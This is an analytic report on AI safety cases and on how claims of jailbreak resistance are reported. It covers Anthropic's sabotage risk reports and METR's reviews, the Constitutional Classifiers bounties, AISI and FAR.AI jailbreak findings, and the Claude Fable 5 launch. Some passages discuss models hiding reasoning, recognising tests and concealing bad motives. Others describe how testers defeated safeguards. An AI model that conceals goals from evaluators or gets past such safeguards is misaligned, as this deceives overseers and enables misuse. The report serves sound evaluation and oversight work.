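| Sub-claim B | If someone uses the assistant for a new kind of attack, the company will notice and withdraw it within seven days |
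| Evidence for A | Out of 40 hacking exercises, non-experts solved 4 with a search engine and 5 with the assistant as well; apprentices solved 20 |
| Evidence for B | Written procedures, and a rehearsal in which staff met the deadline |
| Assumptions | The exercises resemble real attacks, and the volunteers tried as hard as an attacker would |
| Conditions for lapse | The company changes the model, adds a tool or publishes the weights, or 30 June passes |

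The company first splits the top claim into A and B, which together cover every attack, because an attack is either of a known kind or a new one. It then replaces A, which it can't measure directly, with a score on exercises. This second step is riskier because it works only if the exercises are good stand-ins for real attacks, which is one of the assumptions Barnett and Thiergart want developers to justify.

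Next, the company looks for defeaters. A defeater is a reason that would make a step of the argument fail if it were true. The company finds three:

- Its staff want to release the assistant, so they may have picked exercises that it is bad at. The company has outside experts choose a new set, and the scores barely change.
- A skilled attacker might get more out of the assistant than a novice does. The company repeats the exercises with apprentices, who solve 21 with the assistant and 20 without it.
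- A new kind of attack might do its damage in less than seven days. The company has no answer to this.

Goemans and colleagues list versions of the first and third in their template. The third matters a great deal under Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied to part of that template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The company therefore has to change the product or the argument, or assess the remaining risk and openly accept it, rather than just mention the problem in a limitations section. Barrett and colleagues point out that assessing and accepting the risk is awkward in this case, since nobody can sensibly estimate the harm from an attack that nobody has thought of.

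### How one new tool breaks the case

In April the company gives the assistant a tool that lets it run code and read the results. The case lapses immediately, because all the evidence for sub-claim A came from an assistant without this tool. The claim may still be true, but the company no longer has evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo improved with better scaffolding, which shows how much such a change can matter.

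Suppose the company repeats the exercises, and non-experts with the assistant now solve 17. That is fewer than the apprentices' 20, so a summary table could still record the assistant as "below threshold". But the margin of safety, the distance between what a model can do and what would be dangerous, has fallen from 15 exercises to 3. Clymer and colleagues say developers must either have a margin wide enough to absorb later improvements in scaffolding, or watch for such improvements and be able to withdraw the model. At 17 out of 40, the company should assume that some user will soon close the gap.

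A new model version can undermine the argument in the same way, but less visibly. If version 1.1 has had more training on code, the company could argue that it is similar enough to version 1.0 for the old results to apply, but that similarity is a new sub-claim that needs its own evidence. Publishing the weights would invalidate sub-claim B instead, because the company can't withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

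### When "it can't" is no longer true

If non-experts reach 20 exercises, the company needs a different kind of argument. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds and explain them by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | The robber | The claim about the assistant | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Is an infant | It can't give serious help, even without safeguards | A new tool brings out more ability |
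| Control, or safeguards | Is in jail | It could help, but the safeguards prevent this | An attacker gets past the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | Does not steal | It could help, but it reliably refuses | It behaves badly on rare requests that nobody tested |
| Deference | Can't get at the diamond, according to the head of security | A credible AI adviser judges it safe | The adviser is wrong or dishonest |

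A company could call its model "safe" after making any of these arguments, but their implications are very different. An inability argument means there is little to protect against. Under a safeguards argument, the model would be dangerous without its protections, so a reader should ask how well they have stood up to attack. Evidence for one argument also doesn't carry over to the other. The invented team ran its 520 prompts with the safeguards on, so its result has some bearing on a safeguards argument but none on whether the model is capable of harm.

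Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down the list as AI becomes more powerful. They rate tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but of little use for very powerful systems, which would probably have some of those capabilities. None of the 16 example arguments they assess gets full marks for all three of practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems.

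The researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". At Anthropic, these arguments have already failed for known chemical and biological weapons. The arguments that could replace them are harder to build. Geoffrey Irving, research director at the UK institute, wrote that full safety cases were not yet possible for models significantly more advanced than those of the time. Goemans and colleagues didn't think a case covering all of a leading model's risks was feasible even then. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a sketch of an inability case, with a warning that such a case might not be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems.

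### How much confidence a case deserves

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried this on the claim that a developer could withdraw a model within seven days. That claim rests on three smaller ones: the developer will detect a new attack within one day, update the safety case within five, and take the model offline within one. Each depends on evidence and on an assumption that the evidence is relevant, which makes six components. The seventh is the assumption that the three smaller claims are together enough to establish the main one.

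They combined the components in two ways. The product method multiplies their probabilities. The sum-of-doubts method adds up each component's chance of being wrong and subtracts the total from 1. With illustrative figures that included 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence, the product method gave an overall confidence of 20% and the sum-of-doubts method gave zero. For 95% confidence overall, each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3%, and these components are only a fragment of a full case.

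The arithmetic is just as harsh for a longer argument. If ten steps must all hold, and each has a 95% chance of holding independently of the others, the chance that they all do is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

An official who concluded that the case is little better than a coin toss would be assuming that the ten steps fail independently. In Barrett and colleagues' example, the detection, the update and the withdrawal might all depend on the same people and budget, so one cause could make all three fail. If a single shared cause accounts for all the doubt about the ten steps, they either all hold or all fail, and the overall figure is 95%. If it accounts for half the doubt about each step, the figure is about 75%. If no two steps ever fail together, it is 50%, the same figure the sum-of-doubts method gives. Barrett and colleagues say that this method also assumes independence, but 50% is the lowest possible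 figure however the errors are related.

Shared errors therefore make a chain of steps safer than the product suggests. They have the opposite effect when several arguments support the same conclusion. Suppose a developer has three separate reasons to think a model is harmless, any one of which would be enough, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 1,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the model behaved well because it recognised every test, and this would make all three reasons wrong, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 5%, or 50 times as high.

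The product method also tends to give vaguer cases higher scores, because splitting one loose step into three explicit ones adds two more numbers below 1 to the multiplication. Barrett and colleagues conclude that reliable figures are very hard to produce, but that trying to produce them improves a case by showing which doubts matter most. They also tried having language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, although the panel could repeat the same mistake every time.

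An author can sometimes be more confident in a safety claim by making it weaker. "This model poses no cyber risk" is very hard to support. The author may have much better grounds for claiming that the chance of damage above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage. A decision-maker can also weigh that stated risk against the benefits of release.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Clymer and colleagues write that the resulting arguments often leave out important considerations or threat models, and that evaluators may not notice the gaps. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern in 2009 after investigating the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk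 cases" that would direct attention to possible failures.

The objection applies to the coding assistant because the exercises could be too hard without anyone at the company cheating. Staff who expect the assistant to be harmless will see a low score as confirmation, and are less likely to ask whether easier exercises would have given a different result.

Barrett and colleagues accept that people who write a safety case will reason towards the conclusion they want. They compare these writers to defence lawyers, whose bias does little harm as long as there is a prosecutor. In their procedure, the writers first search for defeaters themselves, partly by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Coworkers who were not involved in the case then attack it, followed by outsiders, and the writers revise it after each round. As evidence that outsiders help, Barrett and colleagues cite a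 review that uncovered a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that independent experts write a full risk case, with at least as much expert effort as the safety case, for the regulator to read alongside it.

These are good replies to the charge of bias, but they depend on the two sides being evenly matched. A prosecutor can compel witnesses, whereas someone reviewing an AI company's case usually sees only what the company agrees to share. Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether answering a defeater should make readers more confident than they were before anyone raised it, or only restore their earlier confidence.

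### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic has published several arguments of this kind, and METR has reviewed some of them, so readers can see what an outside challenger adds. The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025). The report explains that it is called a "risk report" because it describes the existing level of risk, without claiming to have met a level set in advance.

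The pilot covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) based its low rating partly on three claims about Claude Opus 4:

1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next, although it might still misbehave in rare, isolated contexts.

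Anthropic said the argument also applied to Opus 4.1, but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, two newer models that were already out when the pilot appeared. It also said it did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, but listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. The most instructive was the scope of Anthropic's second claim, that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic used this claim as a reason to think the model had not deceived its testers. But recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a bad motive, might be simple, so the claim could be true without supporting that conclusion.

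Anthropic redacted details of how it trains its models and filters their data, how the models differ, and the status of its internal research. METR saw the full text and found the redactions reasonable. It had limited ability to check Anthropic's other answers because it had interviewed only one employee to look for inconsistencies. Still, its questions led Anthropic to revise the report. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning, but then looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

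Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with four claims. The table lists shortened versions of them with the verdicts from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with coherent, dangerous goals | Mostly agree |
| An assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals | Agree |
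| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| Limits on its abilities, together with safeguards, make ambitious harmful actions very difficult | Agree |

METR thus agreed that Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals and found none, but was uncertain whether Anthropic would have found them if they had been there. A summary that quoted only the second row would make a null result seem reassuring. This doubt also affected three of the report's eight routes to catastrophe, which METR thought relied too much on this one assessment. METR still accepted the overall rating of "very low but not negligible".

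METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mostly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. In its later review of Anthropic's case on automated research, METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

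The public version of the Opus 4.6 report has five redactions, four labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR judged that disclosing these passages would not have significantly improved public understanding, although it thought Anthropic could release some of the information in one. Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's review but did not do so. METR did reword one minor point to reveal less, and it wants future agreements to cover redactions only. After Anthropic revised the report in March, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

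Anthropic warned that part of its argument would not apply to all future models, because it relied on experience with Opus 4.5, a similar earlier model. METR thought the newer model already differed too much from Opus 4.5 for that experience to give strong assurance. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes in a footnote that another Anthropic argument, from February, covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

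Anthropic wrote a new argument about misalignment for that model in April and narrowed some of the wording three days after publication. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company clarified that testers had attacked one key component of a safeguard, not the whole safeguard, and that some passages covered only risks similar to those it had identified in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. Anyone who had quoted the original wording would have overstated both points, but could find the corrections in the log.

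Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains an example of an assumption that failed without anyone noticing. Mowshowitz's blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter. A list of lapse conditions would not have helped during those months, because nobody knew that one had been met. Authors should therefore say who checks each assumption, and how often. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the report but had not done so. METR later reviewed the section on automated research.

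### What the safety frameworks leave unstated

A safety case also needs a definition of acceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues leave this to someone other than the people writing the case, because it involves weighing harms against benefits. In practice, AI companies set their own standards in safety frameworks, the policies that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

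The frameworks scored poorly on the premises that a safety case would need to take from them. Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified, so a case built on such a framework could easily miss a threat model. Phrases such as "may consider" left companies free to decide later whether to act, even on steps as important as pausing development. Under a framework this vague, the coding company could score 17 exercises out of 40 and decide afterwards that this was acceptable.

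Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company with a framework that contains few commitments might still be careful in practice, and low scores are unsurprising in a young field. But a framework that combined the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could state much more than they do without inventing anything.

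## Reporting tests of jailbreak resistance

A company that can no longer show that its model is too weak to be dangerous has to show that its safeguards work. The main evidence is usually a test in which people or programs try to jailbreak the model. Claims based on these tests become less reliable over time. Testers measure how well the system resists the attacks they tried, but an attacker can search for a different one that works. Attackers also share what they find, so a jailbreak that took an expert weeks to discover may take others minutes to copy. The upper bounds for clean tests are little help here, because attackers deliberately send requests unlike those in the test.

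Reports of successful attacks go out of date too, because developers fix the weaknesses they hear about. Whether an attack succeeds or fails, the result describes one version of a system on one date.

### Average, worst case and cost

Suppose testers try 100 attacks on two systems, A and B, and use each attack to ask the same ten forbidden questions. Both systems give 50 harmful answers in 1,000 attempts, so both have an average attack success rate of 5%. On system A, 50 of the attacks get one answer each. On system B, five attacks get all ten answers and the other 95 get none. Someone who wants all ten answers would have to find ten working attacks on system A but only one on system B.

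The most successful attack gets one answer out of ten from system A and ten out of ten from system B. Reporting the worst case shows this difference, which an average across attacks hides. However, testers can report only the worst case they found, and a more successful attack may exist.

Testers can also measure the time or money it takes to find a successful attack. Someone who tried the 100 attacks on system B in random order would need about 17 tries, on average, to find one of the five that work. If only one worked, they would need about 50 tries, or three times as many, but the worst case would still be ten out of ten.

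An average is a reasonable measure for something like insults, where each bad reply does a little damage. For help with weapons, an official needs to know the worst case and how hard it is to reach. The average also depends on which attacks it includes. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading closed models with both single prompts and longer conversations. The combined results ranked the models differently from either kind of test alone.

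### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented example of a claim of jailbreak resistance and its aftermath comes from early 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes automatic filters that check what users send to a model and what it writes back. Anthropic had tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find faults. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 per report for getting the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the system was built, and for most of the programme let them resubmit once after learning which answers had counted.

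The participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions, even when the researchers accepted answers with half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that standard. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

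In the abstract, Sharma and colleagues claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak that could extract answers with a similar level of detail to an unguarded model's "across most target queries". That is accurate, and more careful than most such claims. But Anthropic paid for answers with half that detail, so participants had little reason to aim for the stricter standard used in the claim. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. They also note that the scores probably overstated how useful many high-scoring answers were, because participants had found ways to satisfy the automatic grader.

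Anthropic paid out about $95,000, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys. Most of the money therefore went to people who had got at least some of the answers. Readers would find this hard to guess from the phrase "no universal jailbreak".

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a figure given in the paper's methods section but not its abstract. Sharma and colleagues then built an updated version for chemical weapons, which raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to running costs. They tested this version with automated attacks. Anthropic's blog post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 such attacks succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one.

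Anthropic had a prototype that had withstood human attackers but refused far too many requests, and an updated version that was practical to use but had been tested only against automated attacks. In the post, Anthropic described the updated version as having achieved "a similar level of robustness". Nobody could know that yet, because the two tests measured different things.

### The public demo

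On 3 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons in detail. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat exchanges and roughly 3,700 hours of work. A chart in the post gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first question, so the participant count may leave out those who tried and failed. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another attack borderline and decided that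 the other two did not qualify. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic argued that the demo was easier to attack than a real product. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses. Both points are fair, but real attackers can take longer than a week and don't have to report what they find.

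The demo tested a different system with different questions, so it did not disprove the claim about the prototype. The two results are also closer than they seem. If people found universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour test would still find none about 44% of the time. This comparison is rough because hours of red-teaming aren't interchangeable, but it shows that a single success or failure provides little evidence of how the two systems differed in strength.

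### What people heard

News coverage before the break was more confident than the paper. The headline of VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* presents an average over machine-generated attacks as a general property of the method. About 440 of the 10,000 attacks got through, and the average doesn't show whether they had anything in common. Sharma and colleagues checked this and found that no single way of altering the prompts got answers to all ten questions in that test. That finding would have made a more informative headline than the 95% figure.

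MSPoweruser ran the headline *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore*, but Anthropic had not yet put the classifiers into its products. MediaPost reported that the system "has held" against more than 3,000 hours of attacks, but did not mention the prototype or the partial successes in that sentence.

A report may be most misleading when each of its statements is roughly true. A newsletter item, *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*, says that the system withstood thousands of hours of human attacks and then reports minimal increases in refusals. The system that people attacked for thousands of hours refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, but a reader of the item would naturally assume that one system had achieved both results.

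Some journalists reported the limits. The Decoder wrote that the system might not stop every universal jailbreak, that new attacks could defeat it, and that Anthropic recommended using other defences as well. Anthropic's post listed these points in a short limitations section, which probably made them easier to include.

Anthropic handled the break well. It added the results to the original post on 13 February, so anyone who followed an old link to the claim would also find the successful attack. It also disclosed that its grader had made mistakes and that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks against an updated version of the system, in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

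### From minutes to hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the broadest public record of such tests. Its Frontier AI Trends Report states that AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, but also reports progress. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak to one leading system. Jailbreaking another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

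The increase is evidence that safeguards improved, but it covers only two systems and one kind of request. It also measures how long the first person takes to find a jailbreak. If someone published the seven-hour jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes, as the expert did with the earlier system. AISI adds that its measure does not capture whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

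In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, calls the time it takes to jailbreak a model "a pretty rough metric". Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The difference between kinds of request may explain why a system card can show strong protection on the same day that people post harmful replies online.

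The comparison became broader as others repeated it. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a change from minutes to hours "between model generations" and calls it a roughly 40-fold improvement. Computer Weekly then reported the change as occurring "across multiple model generations", which turned a comparison of two systems into a trend. Neither passage mentions biology, though both state that every system remained vulnerable.

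*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke 12 published defences using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

### The record in 2026

Anthropic continued to improve its classifiers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that by January testers had spent more than 1,700 hours red-teaming the successor system and had found some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) credits the British and American government institutes, among others, in its acknowledgements for attacking versions of the system. In February, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An official relying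 on the January result would have needed an update about a month later.

AISI was still jailbreaking new models in the middle of the year. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks and took measures against them before release, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

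A few weeks later, the same model did very well in another test. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates what an attacker using its automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts this cost at $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and estimated that finding one with the toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

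These findings about GPT-5.6 are compatible. The institute's experts attacked versions from before the launch, and OpenAI then responded to their findings. FAR.AI recombined known techniques automatically. Its results are more useful for comparing models, because it tested all four with the same attacks. The institute's results are better evidence of what a skilled and determined attacker could do. FAR.AI acknowledges this limit, calling its result "not a certificate of safety" and noting that for some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

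The lesson about adaptive attackers also applies to monitors, which watch other AI systems for misbehaviour. In a November 2026 case study, UK AISI concluded that the way evaluators select attacks can make tests of monitors misleading.

### How an average hides a weak category

In June 2026, Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence published *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a test of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The test used four types of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three AI judges reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it if at least two agreed that the reply was harmful.

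By this count, Opus 4.8 gave 1,620 harmful replies in 66,954 attempts, or 2.4%. About 70% of the attempts were of one type, which succeeded only 0.18% of the time. Without that type, the rate is 7.7%. A company could truthfully announce that its model had "resisted 97.6% of attacks", but adding weak attacks to a test raises that figure without making the model safer.

The most successful type of attack worked on 11.5% of requests. Within that type, the rate was 3.0% for intellectual property and 27.6% for child safety. The child safety rate is more than 11 times the overall average. Few people would want a summary that gives a copyright violation the same weight as harm to a child. Even a breakdown by category can hide the high rate for child safety if it pools all the attacks. One of Franco's charts does this and shows Opus 4.8 as about 96% robust on child safety.

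Franco later revised the study, replacing the three judges with a panel of five and requiring four of them to agree. The rate for child safety fell from 27.6% to 18.6%, although the model was the same. The new rule also reduced the number of confirmed harmful replies from Opus 4.8 to 1,315.

The revision added a newer model, Fable 5.1. The two types of attack that all three models faced succeeded 2.7% of the time against Fable 5, 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. But Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%, and Fable 5.1 was slightly better than the other two on child safety, so a newsroom and a school could reasonably choose different models.

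Part of Fable 5's lead comes from replying less often. It gave a reply of some kind to 56% of these attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, the strongest type of attack succeeded about equally often against both models, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Not replying does protect against harm, but a developer who later makes the model more willing to answer could lose that protection.

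Franco's figures have limits. A different AI model carried out the attacks on Fable 5.1, so some of its decline may reflect a stronger attacker. The tests left out some of the filters and monitoring that surround a commercial product, which would make real attacks succeed less often. Nobody has checked the judges' verdicts by hand on a large scale. The worst of 55 subcategories will look bad partly by chance, especially when some contain as few as 28 requests. Authors who report a worst category should give its sample size and, if they can, test it again with new requests.

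### A reporting form

A short form would prevent many of these misunderstandings. The table fills one in for Anthropic's two tests from early 2025.

| Item | Bug bounty on the prototype | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour covered | Detailed answers to ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Detailed answers to eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Attackers' skill | 183 active participants, from newcomers to experienced red-teamers | 339 members of the public; skill not reported |
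| Access | Chat with the guarded model, an outline of its design, and usually one retry with feedback | Chat with the guarded model and feedback from an automatic grader; safeguards unchanged all week |
| Hours | About 4,700 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Incentives | Up to $15,000 per report | $10,000 and $20,000 prizes, announced on the third day |
| Partial successes | Nine reports answered more than six questions in at least half the detail | Three participants answered all eight questions without a clearly universal jailbreak |
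| Date | Two months; results published in January 2025 | 3–10 February 2025 |
| Known breaks | None of the classifiers; one apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software | One universal jailbreak |

Authors should keep the last row up to date for as long as they cite the result. They should also state how many harmless requests the system refuses, since a system that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test.

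No test can show that a system is jailbreak-proof. The statement "No universal jailbreak found in 3,000 hours by these testers" only describes a search. The form gives most of what a reader needs to judge how thorough that search was, but people will quote the statement without the form, and the statement alone leaves out a good deal.

The total number of hours doesn't show how they were divided among participants. Active participants in the bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each, by Anthropic's central estimate, and someone working full-time would pass that in the first week. The total also doesn't account for skill, since an expert at AISI needed only about seven hours to break a well-defended system.

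The word "universal" also needs a definition. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a field, but in Anthropic's blog post it had to get answers to all ten questions. FAR.AI requires success on more than three-quarters of requests. By FAR.AI's threshold, some of the nine best reports from the bounty might have counted, at least if answers needed only half the detail.

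A narrower jailbreak may be enough for an attacker. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that in June 2026 Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, and classed the one that prompted a US government response as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

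## Claude Fable 5: a launch claim and what followed

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. On 12 June, a US government order led the company to switch the model off for everyone. Officials had learned of a report that researchers had got past its safeguards. When the model returned on 1 July, Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A model can have narrow jailbreaks without having a universal one, so both the report and Anthropic's claim could be true.

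Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic also offers to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. Fable 5's main protection is a set of classifiers that look for requests about subjects such as hacking, biology and chemistry. Requests they flag go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### The launch post and the system card

The launch post, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), opens by calling Fable 5 a model "that we've made safe for general use". Much further down, it says that an external bug bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Anthropic included several caveats in the text and chart captions:

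- Outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak for long tasks in which the model acts in many steps, but only "so far".
- AISI, the UK institute, had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.
- It is "likely impossible" to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Anthropic's aim was to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.
- Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tests, but nobody tried to evade its safeguards in those tests.
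- Fable 5 resisted an automated attacker better than earlier models did, but the tasks were mostly simple and unlike real attacks.
- The safeguards sometimes block harmless requests.

According to Anthropic's system card, people in the public part of the bug bounty attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, rather than Fable 5. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed took "on the order of 1,000 hours", or about 36 seconds each. They found two jailbreaks, and each worked on only one fairly simple task. The launch post's figure of "over" 1,000 hours may also include a smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself, in which none of 2,000 submissions succeeded.

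The card also describes the participants' constraints. They couldn't connect their own software to the model to automate attacks, or rewind a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. Identity checks and a short schedule limited the number of attempts on Fable 5. The two models' safeguards were also not identical.

Even without these problems, 1,000 hours of testing with no universal jailbreak would be modest evidence. Anthropic's 2025 public demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 1,000-hour test would find none roughly 76% of the time.

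AISI had more success against Fable 5's final safeguards. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but it couldn't reliably get the model to complete one. AISI called these results interim and said that the time and effort it spent did not measure how Fable 5's safeguards compared with others. It was still testing when the model went on sale.

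Another outside group, Trajectory Labs, tested Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards as a stand-in for Fable 5, and got it to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The launch post omits this. It says that on complex, realistic tasks Anthropic had "not yet seen successful jailbreaks on our production system", which is accurate if jailbreaks of the stand-in don't count. But most of the 1,000 hours of testing also used a similar stand-in. If tests that found no jailbreak on Opus 4.8 are evidence about Fable 5, the successful attack should count as evidence too.

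Other tests in the card favour Fable 5. Two more outside testers, 10a Labs and ALICE, completed none of their tasks. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of its short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7. These results support a claim that the new safeguards are much stronger than the old ones, at least against that attacker.

The card also describes the safeguards better than the launch post does. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Outsiders can test this claim because it specifies a type of attacker and a length of time. It would have been much more informative to readers than "safe for general use".

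### What the launch reports kept

Two early reports mentioned the testing but not its results: Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) and an article in Fortune by Nolan (2026), *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Five others repeated the claim about 1,000 hours:

- ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*
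- SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5*
- The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*
- Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*
- TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*

The table shows which of the launch post's main caveats each report kept.

| Report | Repeats the 1,000-hour claim | Universal jailbreaks probably can't be prevented | AISI had made progress | Safeguards block some harmless requests |
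|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nolan | No | No | No | Yes |
| ITPro | Yes | No | No | No |
| SecurityWeek | Yes | No | No | No |
| The Decoder | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Help Net Security | Yes | No | No | No |
| TechCentral.ie | Yes | Partly: new exploits are possible | No | No |

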